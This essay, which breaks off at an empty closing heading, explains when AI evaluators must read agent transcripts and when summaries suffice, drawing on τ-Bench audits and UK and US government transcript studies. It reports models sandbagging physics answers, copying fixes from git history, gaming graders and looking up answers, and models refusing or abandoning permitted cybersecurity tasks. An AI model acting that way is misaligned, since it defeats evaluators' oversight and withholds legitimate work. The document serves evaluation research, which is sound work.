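# When AI evaluators need to read raw model outputs and when summaries are enough

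## What evaluators can read, and what a summary leaves out

AI evaluators test AI systems to find out what they can do and whether they are safe to use. They work at the companies that build the systems, at government institutes and at independent research groups. Tests of early language models usually consisted of a question and an answer, and a person could read both. Many current tests give the system a job to do with software tools, and a system that works this way is called an agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a single attempt can run to thousands of actions and millions of tokens (word fragments) of text. Hardly anyone reads all of that, so evaluators rely on scores, summaries (often written by another AI) and reports from the company that built the system.

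A summary is adequate for some questions and fails badly for others, depending on what is lost between the system's raw output and the published claim.

### One test run, from task to claim

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sketches a coding test in which an agent must repair a login system that has a security hole when the password field is empty. Suppose an evaluator runs this test.

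The record starts with the instructions, which can come from up to three parties. The benchmark's developers supply the task, which belongs to a standard set of test tasks. The developers of the scaffold, the software around the model, supply tools and further prompts. The model's provider may add its own standing instructions. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw because these pieces sit in different places. An evaluator who lacks one of them may be unable to tell whether the agent broke a rule or never received it.

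The model then produces its raw output, which consists of its answers, its tool calls and, where available, its chain of thought (the text it produces while working towards an answer). In this example, the output might include a request to open the login file, an edit, a command to run some tests and a closing message saying the hole is fixed. The harness, the software that runs the test, stores whatever the provider sends back. Some providers send only a summary of the chain of thought, so information can be lost before the evaluator has anything to read.

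Tool results, such as file contents, test output and error messages, come from the test environment. They matter because the model did not write them. The transcript, or log, is the full record of one run: the instructions, the model's output and the tool results. Even a full transcript can lack what the evaluator needs to know. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the words "Your flight has been booked". To find out whether the reservation exists, someone has to check the airline's database.

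Next a grader decides whether the run passed. The grader may be code, a person, or another AI working from a rubric (written instructions for deciding whether a transcript shows a given behaviour). In the login example, code checks that the repaired system rejects both an empty password and a missing one. If the grader returns only pass or fail, the result doesn't show what the agent did to get there. Graders also make mistakes, which is why Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

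The harness adds up the verdicts into a score, say 70 passes in 100 runs, which doesn't show how any single run went. The evaluator then writes a summary, perhaps the score with a few typical failures and a judgement. Finally, the developer or the testing institute writes a report, choosing which results to publish and how to word them.

People use "summary" loosely for several of these things, which deserve different amounts of trust. Direct reading means that a person on the evaluating team reads the raw output, in whole or in part. A scanner is an AI model or a text-matching rule that goes through transcripts and returns labels or excerpts. Someone who receives only these results has a summary, even if the scanner covered every transcript. An evaluator's own summary is safer in one respect, because the team still has the raw output and a colleague who doubts the summary can check it. A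 developer has a commercial interest in the results it reports, and outside readers often have no raw output to check. Some public leaderboards for coding agents, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs along with their scores. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to do the same for the tests they cite when they release a model, with restricted access where privacy or trade secrets require it.

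### When a summary loses nothing

Statisticians call a summary a *sufficient statistic* for a question if someone who knows the summary would learn nothing more about the answer from the rest of the data.

The number of passes is the textbook case. Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and each passes with the same unknown probability *p*. The probability of any particular sequence with *k* passes is

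*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The order of passes and failures does not appear in this formula. Once *k* is known, every order is equally likely whatever *p* is, so the order carries no further information about *p*. Neither does anything else in the transcripts, so an evaluator who knows that the agent passed 70 of 100 runs can learn nothing more about its pass rate by reading them.

That result assumes that runs are independent and that the grader is accurate, and both assumptions sometimes fail in practice. Anthropic staff saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking through the git history (the stored record of changes to the code) left by earlier attempts. Attempts can also fail together because the machine they share has run out of memory. Graders can be wrong too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific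 results. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults repaired and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The 42% was a correct count of the grader's verdicts but a very poor estimate of what the model could do, and nobody could have discovered this from the score alone.

Whether a summary is enough also depends on the question. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each and passes 50 times in total. It might always succeed at five tasks and never at the other five, or it might have an even chance at every one. Someone running a customer service desk wants to know how often the agent would succeed three times in a row on a randomly chosen task. The answer is 50% in the first case and 12.5% in the second, so the total alone isn't enough to answer the question. Adding the number of passes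 for each task to the summary would fix this without anyone having to read a transcript.

It is harder to tell whether the agent earned its passes. Let *a* be the chance that it passes by doing the work, and *b* the chance that it passes by a shortcut, such as copying the finished repair from the project's git history. A grader that checks only the final code measures their sum, *p* = *a* + *b*. Seventy passes in a hundred runs are just as likely with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0 as with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.3. More runs give a better estimate of *p*, but no number of runs graded this way can separate *a* from *b*.

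Safety questions often depend on differences that a score doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues observe that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same final answer as one that never considered it. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of the code. The transcripts differ in both cases, provided that they include the chain of thought.

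Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that a success may not survive a small change in the surroundings. A fix copied from the project's history, for instance, is no use against a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Some people object that finding an unforeseen shortcut is also a skill, and that customers pay for results. This objection seems right if the claim is only that the agent closes this list of tickets in this environment, in which case the score may well be enough. Few published claims are that narrow. Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what the agent produced, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. The same guide includes a rule that its staff do not take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. The two pieces of advice are compatible, because staff read the transcripts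 to find out what the outcome scores measured.

In principle, a better summary could be enough for estimating *a* if it included a "shortcut: yes or no" field for each run and that field were always right. The number of passes without a shortcut would then be sufficient. But a person or a scanner has to go through the transcript to fill in the field, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how often they get it wrong.

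### What a clean report is worth

Three numbers describe a reader's or scanner's mistakes. *Sensitivity* (called recall in machine learning) is the share of true cases that it catches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of transcripts without a true case that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that are true cases.

A scanner's sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and they can differ widely. Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for faulty tasks in a 50-task benchmark, in which their own manual check had found 25. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25. Its sensitivity was therefore 92%, its false-positive rate 48% (12 of the 25 sound tasks) and its precision 66% (23 of 35). Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If only one task in a hundred were faulty, a scanner with the same sensitivity and false-positive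 rate would have a precision of about 2%.

Now suppose that a reviewer finds nothing. How reassuring is that? Say that before the review there is a 20% chance that a model has some problem, for example a habit of cheating on tests. The reviewer catches 60% of such problems and raises a false alarm over 5% of sound models. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the problem despite a clean report is

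(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.84 ≈ 9.5%

With a reviewer who catches 95% of problems and raises just as many false alarms, the share of passed models that have a problem is 0.01 / 0.77, or about 1.3%. The calculation is easier to follow as counts for 1,000 models.

| Out of 1,000 models | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the problem | 200 | 200 |
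| Have it and get a clean report | 80 | 10 |
| Are sound and get a clean report | 760 | 760 |
| All clean reports | 840 | 770 |
| Chance of a problem behind a clean report | 9.5% | 1.3% |

The remaining risk is about seven times higher after one clean report than after the other, even if the two are identical word for word. Missed cases weaken a clean report far more than false alarms do. If the weaker reviewer wrongly flagged 20% of sound models instead of 5%, the chance of a problem behind a clean report would rise only from 9.5% to 11.1%. For rare and serious events such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues similarly advise that the evaluator should focus on missing as little as possible, because a person can easily weed out the false alarms by hand.

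A good reviewer does not guarantee a good report. If the 95% reviewer works for a company that publishes only half of the adverse findings and issues a clean report in all remaining cases, the effective sensitivity of the published reports is 47.5%, and the chance of a problem behind a clean report is about 11.9%. That makes a clean report from this company less reliable than an honest one from the 60% reviewer.

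All this assumes that someone knows the sensitivity. To measure it, an evaluator compares the reviewer's verdicts with the correct answers on a set of transcripts where those are already established, usually by careful human reading. Human reviewers need this check too. Anthropic lists fatigue and patchy coverage among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. If a report gives no sensitivity and no way to estimate it, its readers cannot tell whether the 9.5% or the 1.3% figure applies, or whether the estimate should stay at 20%.

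### Why auditors prefer evidence they obtain themselves

Financial auditors have the same difficulty, since the company they are auditing holds most of the information they need. Their standard on evidence is International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues and national bodies adopt with small changes. Under the edition from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB, 2026), evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained "indirectly or by inference". For example, watching staff apply a control is more reliable than asking whether they apply it. Original documents also rank above copies, and a record made at the time ranks above a later spoken account. Asking people questions is ordinarily not enough, on its own, to establish that there is no serious misstatement.

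This ranking reflects how reliability depends on where information comes from and how someone prepared it. A copy is only as good as the process that made it, so an auditor who sees only the copy has to vouch for the process too. The preparer's interests also matter. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2022), an older edition from the Irish regulator, auditors cannot ordinarily treat an expert the company employs as more objective than its other employees, because the threat to objectivity is always present. An AI developer's own safety team is in much the same position, however able and honest its members are. Each additional person between the transcript and the reader could overlook a problem or leave it out.

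Auditors do not treat the ranking as absolute. An independent source may know too little. Direct observation covers only the moment it takes place, and people may work differently when someone is watching. AI evaluators have a similar worry. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrong because performing too well would bring a penalty. The standard also lets auditors choose whether to examine all items, select specific ones or draw a sample.

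Auditors may also use information that the company produced, but IAASA's edition requires them to obtain evidence, where necessary, that it is accurate and complete, and to judge whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. Management's performance measures, for example, may be too coarse to reveal a misstatement, and a benchmark score can be too coarse in the same way. Completeness matters most when the auditor draws a sample. If the company hands over a list of payments with some missing, a test of that list is less reliable, however carefully the auditor carries it out. For AI evaluators, the equivalent of that list is the sampling frame, the set of outputs they sample from. If a developer has left the worst transcripts out of it, evaluators can't find them by sampling.

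On 5 August 2026, IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 500, open for comment until 15 December. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, describes the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors now need only consider the reliability of information. Under the draft, they would have to *evaluate* it, looking at accuracy, completeness, authenticity, freedom from bias and credibility as the circumstances require. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied some procedure to it. By that standard, a developer's summary that no evaluator has tested would not yet count as evidence.

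### Three questions for every case

Evaluators have had to choose between raw outputs and summaries in quite different situations, but the same three questions help in each.

1. **What is the claim?** A pass rate may need only a count. A claim about how the agent passed, or that it never did something dangerous, needs information that a count does not contain.
2. **Who made the summary?** It might be a scanner with a known sensitivity, a colleague down the corridor or the company whose product is on trial, and the chance that a problem went unseen or unreported differs accordingly.
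3. **Could anyone check the summary against the record?** This requires that the transcripts still exist, that they are complete enough for the claim and that someone other than the summary's author can open them.

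## τ-Bench Airline: scores that hid faulty tasks

τ-Bench is a test of how well AI agents handle customer service. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, developed it, and its airline version has 50 tasks. In each task the agent chats with a customer who wants, say, to cancel a flight or get compensation for a delay. A second AI model plays the customer from a script. The agent can search and change a mock database of bookings, and it has to follow the airline's written policy. Every task has an answer key with the actions that its author considers correct, and an automatic grader compares the agent's result with the key.

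Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline as the case study in their argument for log analysis, the systematic study of an agent's instructions, actions and results by people or AI models. They concluded that half of the tasks were faulty.

### What pass^5 measures

An airline wants an agent that gets a request right every time, so τ-Bench is usually scored with pass^*k*, the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 59%, and one that succeeds 75% of the time has only 24%.

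To estimate it, an evaluator runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least five, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is

C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the share of all possible sets of five attempts in which every attempt passed. With 8 successes in 10 attempts it comes to 56/252, or 22%. Simply raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, and that shortcut is too generous on average. The benchmark score is the mean of these estimates over all tasks.

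Faulty tasks badly distort such a score. If the grader rejects the correct solution, the task adds nothing to any agent's total. If this happens in half of the tasks, a perfect agent cannot score more than 50%.

### How the study found the faults

Kirgis and colleagues had results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run in the same simple scaffold. With five attempts per task, that makes at least 3,250 transcripts.

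They started with the results, looking for tasks in which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded across all agents and tasks in which the more capable agents failed relatively often. The second pattern is more suspicious, because stronger agents should do better on a task that is merely hard. They used these tasks to help write and refine a rubric.

They then had two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, review transcripts in Docent, an AI tool for searching them. The judges saw the agent's full instructions, the transcript, the final submission and the answer key, and decided whether the run deserved to pass. According to the paper's main text, the judges did not see the grader's verdict. But under the rubric in the appendix, the judge must stop at once unless the run failed. If the judges worked from that rubric, the search could find tasks that wrongly fail an agent but not tasks that wrongly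 pass one.

Under the rest of the rubric, the judge first checks for the agent's own mistakes. If the agent clearly broke the policy or ignored the core of what the customer asked for, the judge stops there. Otherwise, it looks for a fault in the task, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or the database, or instructions with several reasonable readings when the key accepts only one. The judge has to cite evidence from the transcript.

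Finally, people checked each task by hand. They confirmed faults in 25 of the 50:

- Nine had answer keys that broke the airline's own policy, for example by cancelling a basic economy booking (the cheapest fare) without any of the reasons that the policy accepts.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions. One did not specify which reservation the customer wanted to cancel.
- Eight had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for cabin upgrades changed the price and nothing else. In another, the date of birth in the answer key differed from the one that the agent's own tools returned.

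Removing these 25 tasks raised average pass^5 across the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had brought out only about half of what the agents could do.

### How much the doubling proves

Removing 25 of the 50 tasks nearly doubled the average score, from 20.8% to 40.0%, but this is little evidence by itself that those tasks were faulty. The search for faulty tasks began with ones that nearly every agent failed, and the two averages imply that agents averaged only 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks with such low scores would nearly double the average whether they were broken or just difficult.

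So the argument depends on the human check, which gives each removal a reason unrelated to how many agents failed the task. For example, anyone can compare a date of birth in the answer key with the one in the database. The two AI judges flagged 39 tasks between them, and the human reviewers disagreed on 14.

The check is stronger for database errors, which are matters of fact, than for ambiguous instructions, because two careful people can disagree about whether an instruction is ambiguous. The researchers who had looked for faults also did the checking, and they confirmed none that both judges had missed. There may have been none, or the researchers may have looked hardest at what the judges had flagged.

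After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that a team at Amazon had already examined the same benchmark in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Amazon's manual check flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had flagged. Two checks that flagged this many tasks at random would share about 12, though this is a weak comparison because both teams may have been drawn to tasks with many failures. All 24 of Amazon's tasks were also among the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged, which makes it less likely that the AI judges overlooked many faults of this kind. The two human checks still differed in odd places, such as when Amazon's flagged task 46 but not task 45, although Kirgis and colleagues found the same fault in both.

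The removed tasks had only 40 points in total, so it is easy to calculate how much the result depends on the disputed tasks. The ranges below cover every possible division of those points.

| Tasks removed | Tasks left | Average pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20.8% |
| Only the 17 with policy, database or grading faults | 33 | 30.3% to 31.5% |
| Only the 20 that Amazon's check also flagged | 30 | 33.3% to 34.7% |
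| All 25 | 25 | 40.0% |

Even with every ambiguous task restored, the average is almost 1.5 times the published one. The direction of the correction is much more certain than its exact size.

The 40.0% is an average over only the tasks that were kept, so it doesn't show how the agents would do on repaired versions of the other 25. If those tasks are harder than the rest even when they work properly, the benchmark understated the agents' ability by less than half. Finding out would require repairing the tasks and running the agents again.

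Work on later versions of the benchmark supports the broad finding. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the successor, τ²-bench, by reading the policy clause by clause before looking at any transcript. This order avoids the bias towards tasks that agents fail. Cao found 15 places in the airline policy where a competent agent could justify more than one action. For example, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any customer change cabin, and it doesn't settle whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight.

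In seven of the 50 airline tasks, the result depended on a gap like this. Agents had passed one of the seven in 9 of 12 attempts, so checking only the tasks that agents almost always failed would have missed it. Removing all seven raised GPT-5's average success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%, and raised two other models' rates by less than a percentage point. These gains are much smaller than a doubling, but Cao measured single attempts instead of five in a row, and left out cases where the answer key contradicts the policy outright.

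Sierra has since included a broad set of fixes from outside users in the next version, τ³-bench. Cao counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. Princeton University's agent leaderboard now has a curated version of the original test, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks.

### Equal scores, different failures

Even without the faulty tasks, an agent scores zero both for refusing a refund that the policy allows and for paying one that it forbids. These are different problems for an airline, especially once customers learn that they can get forbidden refunds by insisting.

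From the 25 sound tasks, Kirgis and colleagues therefore picked 13 in which the script tells the simulated customer to push for something against the rules. An AI judge looked for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The judge counted a violation only if the customer had first pressed for what the agent granted, so a mistaken cancellation that nobody had argued for did not count.

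Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break policy about four times as often. Someone choosing between the two on the published score would not have known about this difference.

The fourfold figure needs some caution because it comes from 13 tasks and the two models were chosen from 13 as an illustration, so the typical gap between models with similar scores is probably smaller. The paper reports the AI judges' precision and sensitivity for finding faulty tasks, but not for the persuasion labels. The figure is good evidence that pass^5 leaves out something an airline would care about, but weaker evidence for ranking particular models.

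Real customers may also challenge rules that the benchmark never tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used AI judges to estimate that the τ³-bench tasks challenge between 31% and 46% of the airline policy.

### A data leak and a useful loophole

For the Princeton leaderboard, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. (Several of them also worked on the Kirgis study.) For τ-Bench Airline, they used an agent from the benchmark's official code repository whose prompt includes a few worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, they used GPT-5 to search the transcripts through Docent, found that the file of examples contained real tasks from the test, and discarded the scores.

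Kapoor and colleagues believe the flaw would have gone unnoticed without automated log analysis. That claim may be too strong, since the file was in the official repository and anyone could have compared it with the test. But more runs would not have exposed it.

The transcripts from this agent were still useful for studying its mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay instead of the correct $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. The leak is no reason to dismiss these errors, because seeing the test questions should have made the agent less likely to make them.

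On other benchmarks, the same team found events that are easy to misread without the surrounding text. In eight runs of AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents came across the answers online. Some noticed this and carried on without using the answers. If the team had only counted the agents that opened the answer page, it would have classed all eight runs as cheating.

Errors in using tools are another example. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, they occurred in 98% of failed runs but also in all of the successful ones, so their presence doesn't explain why runs failed. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators routinely check how common a behaviour is among successful runs before attributing failures to it.

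People on the leaderboard team checked samples of the flagged runs for three of the rubrics and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not estimate how many cases the AI had missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts where it had found nothing.

A run marked as a failure can also be good work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it discovered a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution than the answer key did. The airline might object, since a loophole can defeat the purpose of a rule. Cao found that some agents refused the workaround in such tasks while others used it, and argues that both responses are defensible. If so, the grader's "fail" reflects only one reading of an unclear policy. Someone who reads the transcript can at least see that the agent understood the request and the rules,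 which is what a capability test is meant to measure.

### Is log analysis necessary?

Kirgis and colleagues claim that log analysis is necessary but not sufficient for credible evaluation of agents. They support this with a taxonomy of what can go wrong, which they built by closely reading hundreds of public logs and comparing what they found with reports from evaluation groups. These groups included two government institutes that had examined transcripts from their own tests. They organize the taxonomy around the three inferences that people draw from a score.

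People use an agent's score to infer what it can do. The score is too high if the agent looks up the answers, takes a shortcut or tampers with the grader. It is too low if tools are missing, the grader is too strict, or the agent refuses the task or underperforms on purpose. In one cybersecurity test, installing some missing software packages improved performance by 10%.

They also infer that the agent will be useful elsewhere, but it may not be if it keeps getting stuck on pop-ups or produces work that nobody would accept. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a software repair test.

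They also infer that a capable agent is safe to deploy, overlooking any costly actions, broken rules or dangerous reasoning during its runs. In a study of agents that operate websites, nearly 40% of successful runs violated a policy.

These are examples that log readers noticed and thought worth reporting. They show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often it happens across benchmarks.

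One of the three objections Kirgis and colleagues answer is that better benchmarks would make reading the logs unnecessary. They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut, especially on long tasks. That is convincing about shortcuts, but many of τ-Bench's faults were in the policy, the database and the answer keys, where a careful reader could have found them before any agent ran. Cao found all 15 gaps in the airline policy that way, and *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) lists further audits, one of which inspects the instructions, reference programs and grading logic of agent benchmarks.

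Other faults appear only in a run, not in the task file. In at least three of the 25 tasks, the simulated customer caused the fault. In one it confused the direction of a flight, and in another it cancelled a booking when it should have asked for a certificate.

Repairing a task can also leave the cause of its fault in place. Two of the tasks that Cao examined depend on whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight. τ³-bench changed the customer's instructions so that one task now allows this workaround and the other refuses it, but the policy clause is as unclear as before, so the next task that involves it will have the same problem. Better benchmarks would remove much of the need for log analysis, but someone still has to look at runs to find out whether a benchmark is better.

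Another objection is that only outcomes matter, and that separate tests can cover things like costly mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark has to predict behaviour elsewhere. The objection is stronger than they allow when the harm is recorded. An improper refund appears in the database, so a test with pushy customers and a well-written grader could count improper refunds without anyone reading the conversations. Evaluators would need the transcripts only to find out whether pressure caused the refunds.

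But no such grader could catch an agent that only considered deceiving its evaluators. Reading what agents do is also a good way for evaluators to work out what to test for.

The last objection is that nobody can read millions of words per run, so AI judges do the reading, and their grading can be unreliable too. Using them also costs money that could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a specific behaviour in a finished transcript is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They add that the judge reads the transcript only a few times, while the agent has to process its context at every step, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. Their point about difficulty is plausible. They give no figures to support their reasoning about cost, though the leaderboard team's wasted $1,000 is at least one case in their favour.

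An AI judge can still be badly wrong about something that looks fine. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an AI model reviewed proposed changes to an agent before the system applied them. Six of the changes it approved made the agent measurably worse and had to be reversed. One of them lowered the agent's score on a set of tests from 88.9% to 33.3%. Predicting the effect of a change is harder than recognising what has already happened in a transcript, so this doesn't refute the reply, but it is a reason to keep outcome tests alongside the AI's readings.

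The τ-Bench study is a test of the objection, because AI judges did most of the reading. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5's flags alone, they would have discarded 12 sound tasks. They avoided this because people had only 50 tasks to check. A wrong answer key affects every attempt at its task, so by confirming one fault, a person identifies a problem in at least 65 runs. The persuasion finding would take more reading to check, because whether the agent gave in to the customer has to be judged separately in each of at least 845 conversations. People would have to read a sample of them to learn how far to trust the fourfold gap.

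## Two government institutes read their own test transcripts

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and correct answer keys can give a misleading score. In late 2025, two government institutes published what they found when they searched transcripts from tests they had already run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly found reasons why its scores were too low. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found reasons why its scores were too high. The results were opposite partly because AISI started from failed runs, while CAISI was searching for illegitimate successes.

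### Refusals, unused tools and resignation letters

AISI's study, published in October 2025, covered 6,390 transcripts. Nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, made ten attempts at each of 71 private cybersecurity tasks. AISI replaced the models' names with codes, A1 to A4 for one developer and B1 to B5 for the other, with higher numbers for newer models. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to find a hidden string, called the flag, by analysing or breaking into software. The agent could run code, take programs apart and submit unlimited guesses. If it replied without using a tool, the scaffold automatically prompted it to continue.

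The main result was pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure is much more lenient than the airline test's pass^5, but it suits a safety test because an attacker may need to succeed only once. The newest model from each developer scored 55%.

AISI's researchers first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. They then used software to count messages, tool calls and telltale phrases. Finally, they had GPT-4.1 check the agents' messages one at a time for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible. These scans covered only ten unsolved and ten solved tasks. Checking 90 long transcripts for a single statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 might have cost up to £2,130 per statement. The researchers spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels but did not measure what share of the relevant statements it found.

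The worst fault was in B4, which never engaged with the task in about 30% of its attempts. These transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted this apology as its guess at the flag. Over 710 attempts, B4 used the submission tool 60,000 times. A refusal phrase also appeared in 10% of B5's transcripts, and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%.

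B1, B2 and B3 also failed to call a tool in more than 25% of their messages, although AISI had instructed them to call one in every message. The tools seemed to work, since every model managed to call each of them and very few calls were malformed. Each message without a call triggered another prompt to carry on, and these prompts filled up the model's context window. B4 had the worst fault of the models, but its rate was close to 100% because submitting a refusal counts as a tool call. Judged by this rate alone, it would have seemed to be one of the best at following instructions.

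Other agents gave up. In the scanned transcripts, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short summary of the study, reports that several agents declared the task unsolvable in about 30% of their messages. A1 wrote one such message as a letter, beginning "My dearest friend" and expressing regret that it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. These messages went against the agents' instructions to be tenacious and work without user input. Long messages of this kind tended to come with fewer tool calls, so an agent could use much of its budget without trying anything.

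AISI also set the models to reason at length before acting, but A3 and A4 hardly used the reasoning mode.

### How much too low?

These faults affect a capability estimate differently. Giving up is the most ambiguous. An agent may stop because it has run out of ideas, in which case more encouragement would not help and the score is about right. It may also stop because it correctly concludes that a file is missing, in which case the task is broken. AISI found that giving up was correlated with failing, but its data can't show which caused the other. Low tool use is similarly ambiguous, although AISI suggests that different instructions might have raised it.

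A refusal is almost no evidence about ability, so the score is only a lower bound. The size of the underestimate depends on how the refusals are spread across tasks. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any task each time it tries. Its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, its chance per attempt falls to 14% and its pass@10 to 78%. If it always refuses the same 30% of tasks, its pass@10 is only 62%. AISI measured B4's refusals as a share of attempts but discussed them as if the model had skipped a third of the tasks, which would lower the score more.

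In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) give a more recent and more extreme example. They ran newer models on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 runs and solved the other 11, which gave it a score of 9.4%, a result that looks like a weak model's. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, the same model scored 87.2%. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored zero.

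The jump to 87.2% did not come from a controlled experiment, and Kassianik and colleagues warn that other things may have changed between the runs. A smaller model in the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna, did slightly worse after verification. Still, it is hard to see what besides verification could explain most of a 78-point rise when nine in ten runs had ended in a refusal. Excluding the refused runs would not have given an accurate score either, because the model would have scored 100% on only 11 runs, which may have been unusually easy or innocuous.

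Refusals are part of how a model behaves, so it is reasonable to include them in a score meant to show what an ordinary user can get the model to do. But that score shouldn't be used to claim that the model lacks a dangerous skill, since an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

Findings of this kind can also get lost in a summary. AISI's short summary reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and that "another" triggered the developer's policy detector in 30%. In the full study, both findings are about B5, and the summary omits B4's much higher refusal rate. Someone who read only the summary would think the highest refusal rate was 10%, a third of the actual figure.

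### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI searched old transcripts from three benchmarks for runs that had passed by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the findings in December 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works, which makes the result invalid as a measurement. They divide it into *solution contamination*, in which the agent gets information that gives away the answer, and *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

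Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the model meant to break a rule. CAISI argues that only the evaluator's intention affects whether the measurement is valid. This was a sensible choice for old transcripts, because some of the rules were missing or unclear. The Cybench instructions, for example, did not prohibit agents from looking up the flags online. The definition also makes CAISI's figures poor evidence about the models' honesty.

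CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it had three AI models review each one, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each model received the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric listed known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count, and included an "other" category. For each suspected case, the model gave its reasons, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5.

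According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the team began with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged, for instance, any internet search. Staff read the flagged transcripts and used the reviewers' mistakes to improve the rubric. Transcripts on which the reviewers disagreed helped staff find unclear rules. The reviewers also needed the intended solutions, because without them they often mistook legitimate ways of finding a challenge's flag for cheating.

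People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, so few of these cases are likely to be false alarms. But this check doesn't find cheating that all the reviewers missed, so CAISI presents its rates as lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Models | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
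| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Looked up a later version of the code | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a genuine repair | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Crashed the server without using the vulnerability named in the task | Several, including Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

### How much too high?

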